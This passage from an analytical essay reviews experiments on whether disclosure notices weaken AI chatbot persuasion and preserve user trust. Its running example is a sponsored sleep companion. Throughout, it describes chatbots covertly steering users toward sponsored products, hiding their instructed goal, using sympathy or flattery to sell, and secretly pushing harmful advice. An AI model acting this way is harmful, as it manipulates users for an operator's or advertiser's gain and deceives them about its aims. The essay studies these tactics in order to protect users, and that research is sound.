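The detection figures from the bookshop experiment need more careful reading. After choosing a book, participants answered the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" Those who said yes then picked out the books that they thought the chatbot had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero. A group's average is therefore roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by how accurate those people were. For unlabelled persuasion, that gives

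0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

In the labelled group, 39.9% of people reported bias, and 87.3% of the books they picked were correct. So most of the low scores come from people who reported no bias rather than from wrong guesses.

The other 60% of the labelled group may still have noticed the label. Someone could see "Sponsored" beside a book, decide the chatbot's advice was fair and truthfully report no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw the label but did not connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. If so, they recognised an advertisement but did not understand that the conversation was part of it. The same gap in understanding weakens notices on sponsored posts.

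People often overlook disclosure notices, but this gives the view only limited support because it doesn't show how they would respond if the notices did inform them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of the advertising mostly turned negative once the questionnaire started asking about it. They called it manipulative and intrusive, and some who noticed the disclosure said they felt angry and tricked.

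### Hearing what they already knew

A clear notice can also have no effect if people already know the information in it, as probably happened with the AI label in the UK campaign experiment.

Some users also already suspect commercial motives. The people interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) tended to treat a chatbot as a clever search engine, and they were cautious about it in the same way they were about paid search results. One didn't know whether websites could pay to appear in Copilot's answers but "wouldn't be surprised". *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 56.3% expected advertising in chatbot replies within a year and only 12.5% thought it wouldn't happen.

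These samples are small, and the interviewees came from an academic environment, so the findings are weak evidence of how common such suspicion is. They also concern a general suspicion, whereas a notice identifies a particular message. Someone can believe that chatbots carry advertising and still take a particular recommendation as sincere. Only 35% of Tang and colleagues' participants felt confident that they could tell when a chatbot was advertising. Some people also learned something new from the label in the bookshop, since more people reported bias with it than without it.

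People can expect advertising and still object to it. In a survey of 48 people, 64.6% called advertising in chatbot replies unacceptable and 4.2% called it acceptable. Many worried that hidden advertisements would sway them without their knowledge.

Users' prior knowledge probably doesn't prepare them for a companion designed to persuade them. Years of using search engines teach people that a company can pay to put its link first, but not to wonder who paid for a companion to say "No wonder you're worn out". Prior knowledge therefore explains well why identity disclosure changes little, and it may explain some of the indifference to ordinary advertising labels. It is a much less convincing reason why Ines would be indifferent to learning that the sympathy was part of a sale.

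### Noticing and going along anyway

The remaining explanation, that people learn something new from disclosure but are persuaded anyway, matters most for this view. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating it. In 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated message in favour of it and rated their support again. Few people had firm views on these policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but the researchers told some that an "expert AI model" had generated it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

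Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). Compared with the human label, it lowered the effect by 1.04 points, which could also be chance. The labels made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The other two explanations, that people missed the notice or that most already knew, don't fit these results well. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. People learned something about the source from the label and were persuaded just as much as those who didn't see it.

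The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more authoritative and hidden a negative effect that a plain "AI-generated" label would have had. Older participants also responded about 3 points less to the message when it had the AI label than when it had the human one.

Studies of conversations with AI have produced mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it with facts and evidence over two rounds of chat. The researchers told half of the participants they were talking to an AI and the other half they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike style. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither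 the label nor the writing style significantly affected the drop. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and found that the label mattered a good deal. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who thought they were debating an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which accounted for 3.9 points of the gap in the researchers' statistical model.

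Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake, and that people may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Ballot and colleagues had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Boissin and colleagues found no difference with or without such people. Ines's sleep is closer to a health question than to the topics in most labelling experiments, so she may care more about the source than the participants in those experiments did. Even so, people who knew they were arguing with an AI shifted their answers by several points.

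Boissin and colleagues think that facts and evidence account for most of the persuasion in these conversations. If they are right, following the AI's recommendation after a disclosure can be quite reasonable. For example, earplugs that block the noise will do so no matter who pays Juno. But this argument is weaker when the sponsor influences which facts the user hears, as in the bookshop, where the chatbots gave competing books less attention.

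People also have less reason to resist when the stakes are low. A reader who has asked for wartime fiction and sees five highly rated novels loses little by taking the sponsored one, but might be more careful when choosing a mortgage or a medicine. Before the researchers revealed anything about the sponsorship, participants could swap their book for a dollar. In the labelled group 38.7% kept the book, compared with 37.6% in the unlabelled group and 33.1% among those who had used the search page, and none of these differences was significant. The people who accepted a labelled recommendation seem to have valued their books about as much as the other participants did.

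People can also think less of a source without acting on it less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. The review also covers experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Those judgements do not establish that the label made the arguments less effective, because Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably match how far the messages changed their minds.

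### Whether the effect is small or the studies were

The bookshop experiment found no significant difference from the warning and label, but it could have missed a real one. Salvi and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a difference of about 10 points. Given the uncertainty in their comparison, a gap had to reach about 6.9 points to be significant on its own, and about 9.5 points after correcting for the ten comparisons between groups. If the warning and label really reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, an experiment this size would usually fail to find a significant difference, even without the correction.

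The two groups also took part at different times, the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. Differences between the people who signed up could therefore explain some of the gap, or could have helped hide a larger one.

It is more useful to ask how large an effect the data can rule out. Unlabelled persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over neutral chat, and the warning and label took back 5.7 of them:

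5.7 / 34.4 ≈ 17%.

The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −12.6 to +1.1 points. If we treat the 34.4-point persuasive effect as exact, the warning and label could have removed as much as 37% of it, or slightly increased it. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that disclosure halved the effect, as the intent notice did in the UK experiment, but it doesn't show that disclosure did nothing.

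The evidence on AI labels is more precise. The largest reduction within Gallegos and colleagues' interval would have been 1.73 of 9.74 points, or 18% of the effect. They note that even a small difference could matter across an electorate, but it would be hard for a single reader to notice.

Boissin and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the same data. It favoured a model without the label or the writing style by about 518,000 to 1. The losing model also contained many combinations of label, style and type of belief, and a Bayes factor penalises a model for every addition that doesn't help it predict. The result is therefore strong evidence against the full set of effects, but weaker evidence against a small effect of the label alone.

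### Notices that left out the aim

A more serious objection is that most of these experiments didn't disclose what the system was trying to do. Gallegos and colleagues disclosed an author, and Boissin and colleagues varied whether the partner was an AI or an expert. The link in Tang and colleagues' chatbot was labelled "Sponsored", with further details in a window that almost nobody opened. None of these notices disclosed that the system had instructions to change people's minds or sell them something. People who carried on as before may not have cared about the source, but these experiments didn't test whether they would have cared about the aim.

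Information about a chatbot's slant seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than a comparison group did. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their political and economic opinions again (−0.20), while their general trust in AI chatbots fell only slightly (−0.10). A political slant isn't the same as an operator's instruction, but it gives people a reason to think the chatbot is biased.

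The bookshop experiment is the hardest case for this objection, because its warning partly disclosed the chatbot's aim. But participants didn't learn that the chatbot had instructions to "strongly nudge" them, or that it would praise the other books only faintly. An equivalent warning for Ines would say that Juno sometimes recommends sponsored products. She could read that, agree to it and still not suspect that a question about last night was leading up to a sponsored recommendation.

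## The view that open persuasion can keep trust

Ines could also learn about the commission from Juno itself. Suppose it writes, before recommending anything, "The company that runs me earns money if you buy these earplugs. Here are two other brands that pay us nothing." On the third view, she may then trust Juno as much as before, or more. Supporters argue that admitting an interest is a sign of honesty, and that people accept persuasion when the methods look fair. The main evidence against this view comes from experiments on human advisers, in which disclosing a conflict of interest made bad advice worse or harder to refuse.

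### What an admission can show

An admission is evidence of honesty only if dishonest operators are less likely to make it. To take invented figures, suppose Ines thinks Juno's operator is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Suppose also that 60% of honest operators would volunteer such a notice, compared with 20% of dishonest ones. Once she sees the notice, her odds that the operator is honest become

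1 × (0.60 / 0.20) = 3 to 1,

or a 75% chance. If the law requires the notice and everyone complies, the ratio is 1.00 / 1.00 and she learns nothing about honesty. Candour should therefore earn an operator the most credit where nobody forces it.

People sometimes trust a source more for being open. In a dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain cites research in which managers seemed more credible, at least for a while, after issuing bad news about future earnings. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) likewise note in *The Limits of Transparency* that a disclosure can raise trust when people take it as a sign of honesty.

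Ines also learns from the notice that the operator gains when she buys. The notice could therefore strengthen her belief that Juno is honest but weaken her belief that it acts in her interest.

Sah and colleagues asked about both trust and honesty in one of their later experiments with prize draws. Choosers who had received a bad recommendation rated their adviser's honesty at 3.78 out of 5 if the adviser had admitted the conflict and 3.67 if not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They agreed less that the adviser had put their interests first if the adviser had admitted the conflict (1.67 against 2.33). The admission reduced trust without clearly making advisers seem more honest, even though nobody had told the choosers that the researchers required it. In another of the experiments, advisers who disclosed the conflict rated their own advice as much more honest than those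 who kept quiet did (3.79 against 2.52), although both groups recommended the worse draw about as often.

### Fair tactics and suspect ones

Isaac and Grayson (2017) argued in *Beyond Skepticism* that thinking about a seller's tactics can make people more trusting, because people know about fair tactics as well as manipulative ones. Most research on persuasion knowledge assumes that it makes them warier.

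The researchers first asked more than 400 consumers about 20 common sales and advertising tactics. Some people scored each tactic on six good and six bad traits, and others picked the one word that described it best. People viewed 13 of the 20 favourably, Schonbrun reported in the *New York Times*. They liked offers to match a competitor's price and full refunds on returned goods. They disliked "limited time" sales and paid actors, and found it deceptive when a hired celebrity claimed to like the product.

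Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes an experiment with an advertisement for headphones. Before seeing it, some participants thought about why a company might choose a particular advertising approach, while others thought about what they wanted from headphones. The first group liked the advertisement more than the second did when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to give testimonials.

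In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) then asked whether other researchers had been creating some of the suspicion they measured. Studies often remind participants only that marketers have selfish motives. In three experiments with more than 2,500 people, these one-sided reminders could produce a different level of scepticism from balanced reminders that also mentioned good motives. Some of the evidence that persuasion knowledge lowers trust may therefore reflect how researchers raised the subject.

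On this account, Ines's reaction depends on how Juno sells the earplugs. Grayson suggests that people trust price matching partly because they can check it, so Juno could show noise-reduction ratings for several brands. Juno's "No wonder you're worn out" is harder to defend, because Ines can't check whether the sympathy is sincere, and warmth that serves a sponsor resembles the hired celebrity's fondness for the product. If Juno sells this way, an honest notice might do the operator more harm than good, because it would draw attention to a tactic people already dislike.

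### Openness from influencers and chatbots

Influencers also combine a personal manner with a commercial interest. Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, combined 1,531 results from 251 papers on what makes influencers' posts effective. They expected sponsorship disclosure to help because it may make an influencer seem transparent and therefore honest. They cite earlier work in which disclosure improved attitudes and engagement, but also work in which overt disclosure did harm, and call the literature contradictory. Disclosure was not among the strongest influences they found. Followers' attitudes depended most on how strongly they identified with the influencer, and their intention to buy depended most on how informative and enjoyable the post was.

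These mixed results are compatible with the small average loss of credibility from sponsorship notices, since a few influencers may gain from candour while more lose. Supporters of open persuasion claim only that it *can* keep trust, but they still need to explain when it does.

For chatbots, the closest test is the UK campaign experiment, which used a notice to tell participants the bot's aim. Participants who saw it liked the bot less, but few felt deceived and half the persuasive effect remained. The notice also revealed that the bot had been instructed to hide its aim, so the bot itself was hardly candid.

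When a chatbot argues against something the user has just said, its aim is fairly obvious even without a notice. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they had named themselves. Many of those most committed to a theory resisted. In the quoted examples, they treated the bot as naive but did not accuse it of lying. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it believed whatever anyone told it. A few quotations can't establish how common this was, but they suggest that a user can reject an open persuader's judgement without doubting its honesty. Unlike Juno, however, this bot had nothing to sell.

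### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

All of this assumes that advice stays the same when the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In a well-known experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers gave worse advice when they disclosed one. Cain's dissertation gives the details.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of those two groups learned about this incentive from a note in large bold type under the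 suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Same interests | Conflict, no notice | Conflict, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice more, but the extra discount was less than $2.50, while the advice had gone up by $4. With the notice, estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more. The average guess in the last column is almost correct only because guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out.

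Cain offers two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, advisers expect the other person to discount what they say, so they overstate it to compensate. In moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Loewenstein and colleagues report later experiments that support both, though the evidence for licensing was stronger. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back for fear of seeming too obviously biased. In a separate test, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

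Estimators also failed to discount enough, and Cain describes an unpublished experiment that helps to explain why. He and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted to push their answers up, and others that the person wanted to push them down. Students' answers followed the suggestions closely, and the warnings made no significant difference. People evidently find it hard to disregard a number once they have considered it, even when they know why it was suggested.

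### Following advice while trusting it less

The prize-draw experiments show a different danger: disclosure made people more likely to follow bad advice, even though they trusted it less. Sah and colleagues repeated their first experiment with more valuable prizes, including a $50 voucher, to see whether people would still give in when they had more to lose. Among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse draw, 36% took it when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest and 82% when the adviser disclosed it.

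They then varied how choosers learned of it. The table covers the 96 choosers whose adviser recommended the worse draw.

| How the chooser learned of the conflict | Took the worse draw | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser disclosed it | 92% | 2.69 |
| The researchers' note, and the adviser knew about the note | 72% | 2.78 |
| The researchers' note, and the adviser did not know | 47% | 2.53 |

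Trust was about equally low in all three groups, so it cannot explain why one group took the worse draw twice as often as another. Social pressure from the adviser explains the difference better. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a further pressure, insinuation anxiety, in which people worry that turning down the advice will sound like an accusation of corruption.

Privacy reduced the pressure but did not remove it. When choosers decided after the adviser had left, 59% took the worse draw if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% if the adviser had not. When choosers first decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 88% took the worse draw, and 50% did once they could reconsider alone.

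Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure protects people. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a drug-company grant may be biased without knowing it, and the patient can't tell how much to discount the advice.

When an operator writes "persuade the user to buy these earplugs" into a chatbot's system prompt, the bias is deliberate and a notice can quote it. The notice can then describe the bias accurately and with the clarity that Cain and Banker consider unrealistic in medicine. That clarity may also help explain why quoting the instructions weakened persuasion in the UK experiment. A goal that came from training is more like the doctor's bias, since even the operator may not know how much it affects a given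 reply.

### Which of these effects need a human adviser

A chatbot can give biased advice without having a human adviser's motives. In an experiment on 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator gently nudged them to. A follow-up paper, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

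Moral licensing is different because it depends on guilt. The bookshop chatbots showed no sign of it, since they used much the same tactics with a "Sponsored" label as without one. But the researchers had fixed the chatbots' instructions in advance, whereas a company's staff write the instructions for their own chatbot. Someone who has just added a notice to Juno might feel licensed to write a pushier prompt, as the students with the coin jars did in their own setting. The experiments so far can't detect this, because they hold the instructions constant.

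A companion can learn to exaggerate strategically without anyone intending it, because this requires only a goal and some feedback. If users give less weight to recommendations that carry a notice, and the operator trains the companion to increase sales, training will favour replies that make up for the lost influence. A biased suggestion can also influence people when no one is present, since the students in Cain and Moore's experiment were responding to numbers from a person they never met.

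Social pressure is the hardest to judge. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people imagined they were patients and listened to a recording of their "doctor". Those who heard the doctor admit a financial interest trusted the advice less, but said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing it. A recorded voice was enough to produce the discomfort, but the participants were imagining a human. Whether a companion has the same effect probably depends on whether the user feels it can be let down.

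The wording and placement of the notice could matter. If Juno writes "we earn money if you buy these", refusing may feel like refusing Juno. A banner from the operator gives Ines the same information with less of a personal appeal, and she can order other earplugs elsewhere without Juno knowing. But a companion with a memory can ask the next evening whether she bought the ones it suggested. An operator that wants disclosure to protect users would keep the notice out of Juno's voice and tell it not to follow up. An operator that cares only about sales might have Juno deliver the notice and ask about the purchase later.

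### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's advertising is a commercial test on a much larger scale. In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that they would be separate and clearly labelled, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said that it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts trust ahead of revenue. The first ads appeared below answers on February 9, for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI kept ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics, so a complaint about sleep might not trigger an ad. By August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

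Juno admits that the adviser has an interest, whereas in these promises OpenAI denies that its adviser has one and places the advertiser's message outside the answer. ChatGPT is therefore a test of whether people keep trusting a chatbot with a labelled ad below its answer, which is easier than trusting one that openly tries to sell them something. Microsoft's Copilot comes slightly closer to open selling. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), an "ad voice" introduces its ads by explaining how they relate to the conversation.

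Some rivals have made the absence of ads a selling point. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, so that users would not have to wonder whether it was steering them towards a purchase. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a commercial interest in being believed. It sells subscriptions and benefits if people think ads make a chatbot less trustworthy.

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, mentions widespread speculation among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's answers even before the first ad appeared. A promise that ads won't influence answers does little to settle such doubts, because an honest recommendation of a well-known brand looks the same as a paid one. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the related objection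 that users cannot check whether OpenAI has tilted the answers because they have no access to the model's training.

In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed ads. This is the most direct statement about trust from any large chatbot company, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not say what the metrics were, how large a change they could detect or which groups it had compared. The ads had been running for only 45 days, and the company was using the result to justify expanding them. Even if the claim is true, some users may not have realised they were seeing ads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that people often fail to recognise advertising in chatbot answers even when it is disclosed.

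Outside data cover the ads more than they cover trust. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the search-marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads, which is a separate question from how the ads affect trust.

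KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), from a marketing website, reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited as a source in the answer their ad appeared beside. This is what one would expect if payment did not buy a place in the answer, but it doesn't show that the answers are fully independent of advertising. Some of the other 12% might have been cited because they paid, and an answer can favour a product without citing its maker. A better audit would ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a brand started advertising, on accounts with and without ads, and compare how it described that brand and its competitors.

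Shoppers' behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026) reports that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earned a shop 36% as much as one from a Google search ad. Distrust could be the reason, but so could poor targeting, or users who were curious but not ready to buy. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) supports the poor targeting explanation. Sostav.ru's *Более 14% рекламы в ChatGPT не соответствует запросам пользователей* (2026), from the Russian trade press, reports that just over 14% of ads didn't match the user's query. Mismatches on that scale would probably explain only part of the gap.

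Rijo calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser at Google's rate of return, while one known account paid $1.72. Advertisers who pay that much will want better results, and the bookshop experiment suggests that a chatbot could provide them by arguing for products rather than just displaying them. OpenAI said in January that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. Whoever wrote the instructions for those replies would have to decide how openly the chatbot should sell. Users' reactions to the replies would test open persuasion far more directly than their reactions to a labelled box under an answer.

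## Which information in a disclosure changes the response

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions about what Juno's notice should include. In the UK experiment, the card about the bot's intent halved the bot's effect on people's opinions. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to how many people chose a promoted book.

### The two results on one scale

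Opinion shifts and book choices are measured in different units, so the simplest comparison is the share of the persuasive effect that each notice removed. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 6.3 with the intent card, so the card halved the effect. In the bookshop, persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with neutral chat placement. The warning and labels reduced that increase to 28.7 points, or by about a sixth.

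The bookshop figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from a slight increase to a 37% cut. For the UK card, the adjusted estimate is 6.8 points, with an interval of 4.4 to 9.2, or 35% to 73% of the effect. The two ranges barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Much of the disagreement disappears on a different scale, though. With the notice, the odds of choosing a sponsored book fell from 1.58 to 1.25. A standard formula converts that into standard deviations:

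d = ln(1.58 / 1.25) × √3 / π ≈ 0.13.

The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.28, which includes the UK result of 0.25. The bookshop chatbots were far more persuasive to begin with (about 0.8 standard deviations, against just under 0.5), so even an equal reduction would have been a smaller share of their effect. The share is more useful for Ines because it shows how much influence is left. Still, the two experiments contradict each other less than their headline results suggest.

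### Goal, instructions and the order to conceal

The UK card named the bot's goal, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had been told to hide the goal. The bookshop notice disclosed payment and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, which comes close to stating its goal. It didn't mention an order to hide the goal because the labelled chatbots had none. Salvi and colleagues told them to disclose the sponsorship whenever they mentioned a promoted book.

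The UK experiment tested these parts only together. The best evidence on each part comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. One experiment covered housing policy and the other 15 issues, including the minimum wage and the death penalty. Some participants first read a general warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information "in a biased or selective way", without being told that this chatbot was doing so. In the second experiment, another group also read that the bot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with a particular statement.

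The general warning cut attitude change by 46%, close to the UK card's effect. Also naming the bot's goal made no significant difference, with the general warning reducing attitude change by 3.2 points and the fuller one by 3.5. Neither warning quoted any instructions or mentioned concealment. At least in politics, a notice can nearly halve persuasion without any of the three things that set the UK card apart.

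Naming the bot's goal could still make a warning more effective. The reported test implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.6 points for the difference between the two warnings. Naming the goal could therefore have removed another three points, about as much as the general warning did, without the experiment detecting it. The goal may also be unusually easy to guess in politics. A bot that argues against someone's view of the death penalty reveals its goal within a few lines, whereas one that says "Tell me about last night" gives no hint that it is promoting earplugs.

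There is little evidence on the effect of disclosing the profit motive alone. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to products a human recommends. There was no such drop in the bookshop experiment, where people who saw the warning and labels were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar as people who didn't.

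### Explaining how the advice is slanted

Unlike the bookshop notice, the general warning explained how the advice might mislead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more detailed explanation. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for personal advice, and the chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply showed the kind of pressure it used. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the notice and tags, and 3.3 points with them.

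| Experiment | What the notice told people | Outcome | Share of the effect removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some products, and which ones | Choice of a free book | 17% (−3 to 37) |
| Orchinik and Rand, general warning | AI can be prompted to persuade and may be one-sided | Political views | 46% (33 to 58) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This bot's goal, method, instructions and order to conceal | Support for a policy | 54% (35 to 73) |
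| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and hidden incentive in each suspect reply | Belief about a personal matter | 78% (52 to 106) |

All the intervals except the one for the 46% are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the effect without a notice. The UK figure is 54% rather than 50% because it uses the adjusted estimate.

The notices probably removed a larger share of the persuasion than either Orchinik and Rand or Smith and colleagues measured. Orchinik and Rand's bots mostly argued against people's first answers, and Smith and colleagues chose topics on which people's starting belief was low. Extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again, so some of the change would have happened without persuasion, and no notice could have removed it.

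The pattern fits the idea that people resist a message better when they know how it is slanted, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. Smith and colleagues' interface also called the chatbot manipulative, which is a judgement as well as a fact. Some participants may have reported less change because they could tell what the researchers hoped to find.

Their tags also relied on inside information, since the chatbot recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators. Juno's operator could build tags like these, but an outside watchdog would struggle to.

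### A label that lowered trust but not influence

Accurately describing a chatbot's slant doesn't always reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For others, the banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

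Both banners reduced trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made people a little less willing to use it again. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. The intervals include reductions of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, so a small effect is possible. The experiment had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so nobody can calculate what share of the flattery's effect the banners removed.

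People who saw the banners felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings that the label doesn't change. Their banner was also generic, and people may accept that flattery sways others without thinking it sways them.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to Ines's evenings with Juno. Juno's message, "You shouldn't have to put up with that noise," takes her side, as the flattering chatbot's replies did for its users. A notice that Juno tends to agree with its users might lower her trust in it without making her any less sure that the tourists upstairs are to blame.

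Trust also fell further than reliance in Smith and colleagues' experiment. Participants' belief in the chatbot's good intentions dropped by 0.84 standard deviations, while their intention to act on its advice dropped by 0.52. Testing a notice only for its effect on trust would therefore overestimate how much it protects users.

### Opinions, free books and existing views

The numbers don't support another possible explanation for the gap between the UK and bookshop results, that it comes from the type of outcome measured. An opinion can shift by a few points, while a shopper either takes the sponsored book or doesn't, so a notice might weaken the chatbot's influence without changing many choices. But if the notice had halved that influence, about 44% of shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book, and 55.5% did.

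The situation may matter more than what a disclosure says. Someone who doubts a chatbot's argument for a policy can draw on what they already know about it, but a shopper who doubts its praise for one novel still has only its flat descriptions of the other four, and loses little by choosing badly. No study has tested the stronger notices with a real purchase. Orchinik and Rand asked people in the housing experiment to direct a $100 donation to one of two charities, but they averaged that choice with the answers to four opinion questions.

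Firm prior views don't seem necessary for a notice to work. Smith and colleagues gave people topics they were relatively unsure about, and the notices still removed most of the shift. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the effect of the warnings did not vary significantly between topics, though the estimate for each topic was imprecise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that prior support changed the card's effect on anger and counterarguing, but they did not report the same test for persuasion.

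A simpler explanation is that fewer people took in the bookshop notice. It raised the share of people who reported bias by only 17.6 percentage points. If it influenced only those extra people, its effect on them was

5.7 / 0.176 ≈ 32 points,

which is nearly all of the chatbot's 34.4-point effect. This estimate is extremely rough, with an interval from −6 to 71, and some people may have acted on the label without calling the chatbot biased. But it shows that poor uptake could account for the whole gap, even if the notice contained everything a shopper needed.

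The chatbots' different instructions are less likely to have caused the gap between the labelled and unlabelled groups. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the sales tactics the chatbots used, the gap changed by only 0.6 points, although the uncertainty was about five points either way.

The bookshop and UK experiments differed in both the information disclosed and the task. No single experiment here varied both, so we can't tell from the data whether the UK card would have worked in the bookshop.

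### An experiment that would decide

A factorial experiment, which varies several things independently, could determine which information in a disclosure changes how users respond to a companion like Juno. Participants would use the companion for eight weeks while it had no persuasive goal. It would then make one concentrated attempt to persuade them, in a conversation that displayed a notice on screen from the start.

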